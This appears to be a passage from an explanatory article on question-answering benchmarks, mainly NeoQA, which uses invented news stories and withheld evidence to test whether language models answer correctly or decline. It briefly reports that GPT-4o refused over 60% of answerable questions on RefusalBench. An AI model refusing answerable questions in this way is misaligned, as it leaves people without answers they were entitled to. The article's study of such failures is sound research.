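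Li and colleagues give each set a signature that records the date, the model that wrote the questions and its settings, and ask researchers to compare scores only within one set. *LiveBrowseComp* keeps old sets for the same reason. This makes comparisons repeatable, but the longer people use a set, the more of its answers new models will have memorised. A reused web-search set also isn't quite the same test, because the web pages have changed.

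Another solution is to run all the models again on each new set. At the prices Braintrust reports, running 1,329 questions with search costs between $22 and $153 per model, which most research groups can afford. But companies withdraw old models, and after that nobody can test them on new questions.

A developer could also keep one open model and run it on every new set of questions, supplying the articles so that changes on the web don't matter. Because the model's weights and knowledge cutoff stay the same, a drop in its score from 80% to 72% would mean the new questions are about eight points harder for it, and other models' scores would need a similar allowance. The sets would have to be large, since an eight-point change on 200 questions could still be chance.

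## NeoQA: invented news and questions with no answer

Fresh questions, such as those in LiveNewsBench, test models on unseen news only until newer models are trained on it. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) asks about invented events, which no model can have read about in real news. It also removes the evidence from many prompts to test whether models will decline to answer. The models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, mostly answered correctly when the articles contained the answer, but they often picked an answer even when the evidence was missing.

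### News quizzes answered from memory

The project began with a test on real news. Glockner and colleagues took 1,548 questions, dated June 2022 to January 2024, from RealTimeQA, a collection of weekly multiple-choice news quizzes. They added 660 newer questions that run to September 2024, then had GPT-4 Turbo answer all of them without any articles, telling it to guess if it didn't know.

The OpenAI model did better on the older quizzes, and its accuracy dropped sharply around March 2023, nine months before its stated knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the training data from some sources ends earlier than the stated date. Thin coverage of the last months before any cutoff may also contribute.

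GPT-4 Turbo still scored above the 25% expected from guessing on quizzes from after the cutoff, probably because common sense rules out some options. The researchers acknowledge that harder quizzes in later months could explain part of the decline.

### Fifteen stories that never happened

GPT-4o wrote almost everything in NeoQA, in these steps:

1. It wrote 4,000 one-sentence ideas for news stories in 20 genres, and the researchers drew 15 at random.
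2. It turned the idea into a dated event with an outline of 20 to 30 sentences, each stating a separate fact.
3. Software looked up every new name on Wikipedia. If it found a match, GPT-4o had to invent another name.
4. GPT-4o proposed several next events, and software picked one at random. GPT-4o then wrote three versions of it that could not all be true, and software again picked one.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeated until the story had ten events.

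Without the random choices, GPT-4o might retell a real scandal with only the names changed, and a model that knew the scandal could predict how it ends.

One timeline is about Amber Glaze Delights, a dessert restaurant in the invented city of Alveris. A food blogger, Selvia Renek, questions where the restaurant gets its ingredients, the hashtag #SourcingScandal spreads, and a local committee later plans an ethical certification programme. The software rejected a version in which the restaurant closed for an internal audit.

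GPT-4o then wrote three articles on every event for each of four invented newspapers (progressive, conservative, objective and sensational). That makes 120 articles per timeline and 1,800 in total. The paper's summary table gives 150 per timeline, which doesn't match its own total.

### Four types of question

| Type | Questions | Example, shortened | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 839 | What did the author of the #SourcingScandal piece question about the certification programme? | Whether it was robust enough |
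| Time-span | 678 | How many days passed between the announcement of a public forum and the forum? | A number of days |
| False premise | 2,879 | What did that author question about the programme's cost? | Unanswerable: her doubts were about something else |
| Uncertain specificity | 2,952 | What did she question about its ability to address exploitative labour practices? | Unanswerable: no article mentions this detail |

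A multi-hop question needs facts from two places. Here, one article connects Renek with the hashtag and another reports her doubts about the programme. GPT-4o made the last two types by changing a detail in a multi-hop question and keeping its answer options, so a tempting answer is always among them.

The forum question has no printed answer, but it can be worked through with assumed dates. Suppose an article of 3 July 2024 reports that the committee announced the forum that day, and an article of 10 July reports that the forum took place that day. A model has to find both articles, date the two events and subtract, which gives seven days. A real article in the set mentions a survey by the same committee that stays open until 25 July. A model that mistook the survey's closing date for the forum's date would answer 22 days.

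Other time-span questions also require the reader to convert a phrase such as "six weeks ago" into a date, as with the director's resignation in the ferry archive. GPT-4o had instructions to prefer sentences with such phrases. If the text gives no other date, the event counts as having happened on the article's date. Five of the seven open models had this rule in their prompts. The other two, including the strongest, Qwen2.5-32B, got a shorter prompt without it because that prompt had worked best for them in a trial.

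### Removing one fact from the articles

Each question has seven options: the right answer, five wrong ones and "unanswerable". In the full condition, the model gets every article published up to the question date, 83 on average, in shuffled order. Prompts average 28,082 tokens and never exceed 45,484, less than 5% of a million-token window.

For the reduced condition, software picks one fact needed to answer the question and removes every article containing it. Removing a single article would often not be enough, because on average, eight articles contain some of the needed facts.

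"Unanswerable" is the right choice in 4,802 of the 5,959 test cases, so a model that always chose it would be right 81% of the time. Glockner and colleagues therefore use a score that needs both skills:

score = 2 × *a* × *u* / (*a* + *u*)

where *a* is the accuracy on answerable cases and *u* the accuracy on unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-32B was right on about 74% of the first and 42% of the second, for a score of 53. Always choosing "unanswerable" scores zero.

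The table gives the percentage of correct choices for three open models and for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered a sample of 499 cases because the full set was too expensive.

| Question and articles | Phi3 medium | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop, all articles | 79.7 | 76.3 | 79.4 | 88 |
| Time-span, all articles | 53.8 | 66.0 | 67.3 | 84 |
| Multi-hop, one fact removed | 16.6 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 25.3 |
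| Time-span, one fact removed | 17.1 | 41.0 | 62.1 | 58 |
| False premise | 8.3 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 15 |
| Uncertain specificity | 5.5 | 32.7 | 26.7 | 15 |
| Combined score | 19.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 | 42.4 |

Model size made little difference on multi-hop questions when the models were given all the articles. Phi3 mini, with only 3.8 billion parameters, got 79.8% right. But it got 21.0% right on time-span questions, so questions that require calculating a duration distinguish the models much better.

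The lower rows show how often models answered when they should have declined. GPT-4 Turbo chose an answer for 85% of the false-premise questions and for about 75% of the multi-hop questions with a missing fact. It did best on questions that had an answer, but the two larger Qwen models had higher combined scores.

If the software removed the articles that connect Renek with the hashtag, a model could still read that she had doubts about the programme. The models had most trouble declining to answer when this kind of fact was missing, and in 70% to 91% of their errors they gave the original answer as if nothing were missing. A human reader might make the same guess, but without the hashtag the articles don't show whether the question is about Renek or about Mariel Drentoff, a caterer whose worry about the programme's costs for small businesses matches one of the wrong options.

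Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. Phi3 mini's combined score rose from 12.9 to 41.9 because it declined to answer more often, but its accuracy on answerable multi-hop questions fell from 79.8% to 53.8%. Qwen2.5-32B's combined score fell by five points.

### More articles, fewer refusals

In a separate experiment, Glockner and colleagues gave the models only the needed articles and then added 20, 40, 60 or 80 irrelevant ones. All the models did best with none added. Most of the drop came with the first 20, about 7,000 tokens, and scores then levelled off. The smallest models lost the most. The added articles came from the same timeline, so their similarity to the needed articles may again matter more than length.

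The trial runs used to choose the prompts suggest that long prompts mainly weaken a model's ability to decline. These runs used three other timelines and only the needed articles:

| Qwen2.5-32B, % right | Needed articles only (trial) | All articles (main test) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop, answerable | 70.5 | 79.4 |
| Time-span, answerable | 54.5 | 67.3 |
| Time-span, one fact removed | 99.1 | 62.1 |
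| False premise | 70.2 | 38.6 |

With the longer prompts, the model gave more right answers but also many more unjustified ones. The questions in the two columns are different, but Qwen2.5-14B had the same pattern. In the short prompts, a time-span question with one missing fact usually came with a single article, so the model often had no second date to subtract. A prompt with 74 articles contains many dates, and the model can calculate a duration from any two of them.

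The researchers also chose each model's prompt by its score on the short versions. A prompt chosen on the long versions might have led the model to refuse more often, so the main results may make the models look somewhat worse than they are.

### Later models

In a follow-up, *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 402 NeoQA questions, each with 18 articles, of which two were needed. In its "thinking" mode, the small model Qwen3-8B did as well with all 18 articles as with only the two it needed. The position of the evidence also mattered much less than it did for questions about Wikipedia passages. But the 18 articles total only about 6,400 tokens. Every prompt also contained the answer, so the experiment didn't test whether models decline to answer when the answer is missing.

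Nobody seems to have published NeoQA scores for a leading model of 2026. Other tests suggest that newer models still had difficulty declining questions they couldn't answer. In *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models refuse when the evidence is flawed, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy, 73.0%, but reached only 36.1% on questions with several documents. GPT-4o refused over 60% of the questions it could have answered.

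*Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports an even lower figure for GPT-6 Sol, which got 94.6% of the answerable medical questions right but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the questions where that was correct. However, it had no warning that some questions had no answer. In earlier work with the same questions, such a warning raised GPT-4o's figure from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%. NeoQA's prompts include a warning, so GPT-6 Sol would probably score above 8.6% there, and perhaps well above it.

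### Guessing the answer to an invented question

A model can't recall invented events, but it can still guess the answers to questions about them. Given four options and no articles, GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered 24.4% of a sample of time-span questions, about what chance would give, and 53.6% of the multi-hop questions. Knowledge and blind guessing alone would produce the multi-hop score only if the model knew 38% of the answers. It can't have known any, so its guesses on those questions were better than blind.

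Glockner and colleagues found no obvious giveaways in the questions. They suspect that a model from the same family as GPT-4o assigns a higher probability to the correct answers GPT-4o wrote than to the wrong ones. Some options do seem to contain a hint, though. One question asks for the name of an installation by an artist who had switched to sustainable materials. The correct answer, "Rebirth in Motion", suits reused materials better than the other options, "Echoes of Harmony", "Resonance of Memories" and "Industrial Bloom".

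A filter could remove questions that a model can answer without the text. *FictionalQA* (2025), another set of questions about invented texts, used only questions that a model got wrong without the text. NeoQA has a similar filter for time-span questions, some of which gave away the dates in their wording, but none for multi-hop questions.

The protection against contamination also weakens once the data is public. A later model that trains on the articles about Amber Glaze Delights can memorize them like any other news. Glockner and colleagues released the data in encrypted form with the key, 23456, beside it. Encryption stops web crawlers from collecting the text by accident, but anyone can decrypt it and post it elsewhere. The paper also prints several questions with their answers. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic library records, claims only the protection that comes from its documents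 being newer than the models it tests.

A model's score on invented news would not exactly predict its score on real news, even if the invented news were kept perfectly secret. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) copied the openings of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, replacing the names, dates and numbers with invented ones but keeping the order of the dates and the logic of the text. All nine models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on reasoning questions about the copies. On questions about time, five lost a statistically significant 4.4 to 15.6 points. The models' wrong answers were rarely the real-world facts, so they weren't simply reciting what they knew. Familiar material seems to be easier to reason about.

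NeoQA scores may therefore be a few points lower than the same models would get on news about people who appear in their training data. *SynthWorlds* (2025) measures this difference by building two matching collections of documents, one with real names and one with invented ones, and subtracting the scores. NeoQA has no matching collection with real names, so the difference can't be measured this way.

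### The questions that GPT-4o removed

GPT-4o saw the whole timeline when it wrote each question, but about two selected sentences were supposed to be enough to answer it. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o answer each question from those sentences alone. They removed the 926 of 2,639 multi-hop and time-span questions on which it failed. They also removed 196 time-span questions whose wording gave away the dates, for a total of 1,122 (42.5%).

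In 91% of the 926 failures, GPT-4o judged the sentences insufficient. It was probably often right, because a question could easily depend on another part of the timeline. But some of the removed questions may have been sound and just too hard for GPT-4o, and the paper doesn't estimate how many. The check removed 39% of the time-span questions and 30% of the multi-hop ones, so the harder date calculations may be underrepresented.

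The check also means that GPT-4o answered every remaining question correctly when given the needed sentences. It removed questions that GPT-4o got wrong, even if a stronger model could have answered them, and it may give GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative, an advantage over Qwen and Phi3. Counting the sound questions in a sample of the 926 rejected ones could show how much this matters.

### What the human check covered

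Three paid annotators judged each of 350 questions, and their majority vote matched the answer key 94% of the time.

| Type | Questions checked | Majority agrees with the key | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 100 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Time-span | 50 | 98% | 0.55 |
| False premise | 100 | 93% | 0.39 |
| Uncertain specificity | 100 | 87% | 0.39 |
| All | 350 | 94% | 0.52 |

Fleiss's kappa extends the agreement measure used for ChronoQA to more than two annotators. The overall value of 0.516 is only moderate, but the low values in the third and fourth rows are partly an effect of the formula. All the false-premise questions have the same right response, so annotators would often agree by chance, which kappa discounts. If each annotator chose "invalid question" 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82%, and a kappa of 0.39 would mean that two annotators agreed on 89% of the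 questions.

The 87% for uncertain specificity is more of a concern, because it suggests that about one question in eight has a debatable answer key. One of these questions asks about the purpose of a sports psychologist's session with a footballer, and adds that the session included guided meditation. The articles give the purpose but don't mention meditation. A helpful person would state the purpose and add that the meditation is unconfirmed, but the multiple-choice format has no such option. Even so, debatable keys for an eighth of the questions can't explain why a model declines to answer only 27% of the time.

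The annotators also had a much easier task than the models. They read two articles, or two sentences for the false-premise and uncertain-specificity questions, and chose from two or three options. Each option came with a justification written by a language model, and for false-premise questions the justification for "invalid" described the exact mistake. The 94% is therefore weak evidence that people would have found these faults by themselves.

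No annotator checked the cases with a removed fact. They depend on another language model's labels for whether each article contained each sentence of the outline. If a model infers the missing fact from hints in the remaining articles, its answer is marked wrong.

### Four newspapers that never disagree

NeoQA's four newspapers differ in tone and in which facts they leave out, but GPT-4o wrote their articles from the same outline. It then had to delete any claim that the outline didn't support, unless the article presented it as speculation. In a real archive, by contrast, two outlets may report different death tolls on the same day, and both may be wrong.

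The late correction in the ferry archive, from 13 deaths to 12, would be hard to produce with NeoQA's method because GPT-4o checked each new event against the earlier ones and fixed any contradictions. Plans can still change in the invented news, as when a town postpones the unveiling of a sculpture, but no newspaper prints a false figure and later withdraws it. The check would also remove the wrong toll from an article like E, which repeats it a year later.

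NeoQA also lacks articles copied from a shared source. An average of about four articles contain each needed fact, but GPT-4o wrote them separately. Real newspapers often print the same agency report, so an early mistake can appear in thirty articles and its correction in one. The dates are also tidier than in real news. The articles about an event apparently all carry that event's date, so no outlet reports it a week after the others, though a reader may still have to interpret phrases like "six weeks ago".

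Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have accidentally left inconsistencies in the timelines, but deliberate ones would be more useful. The software already records which facts each article contains, so it could have one newspaper print the wrong death toll for an invented accident, two others copy it and a fourth correct it a week later. The correct toll would still be known, because it is set when the accident is invented. NeoQA would then need questions about what was true on a given date, which it doesn't have now.
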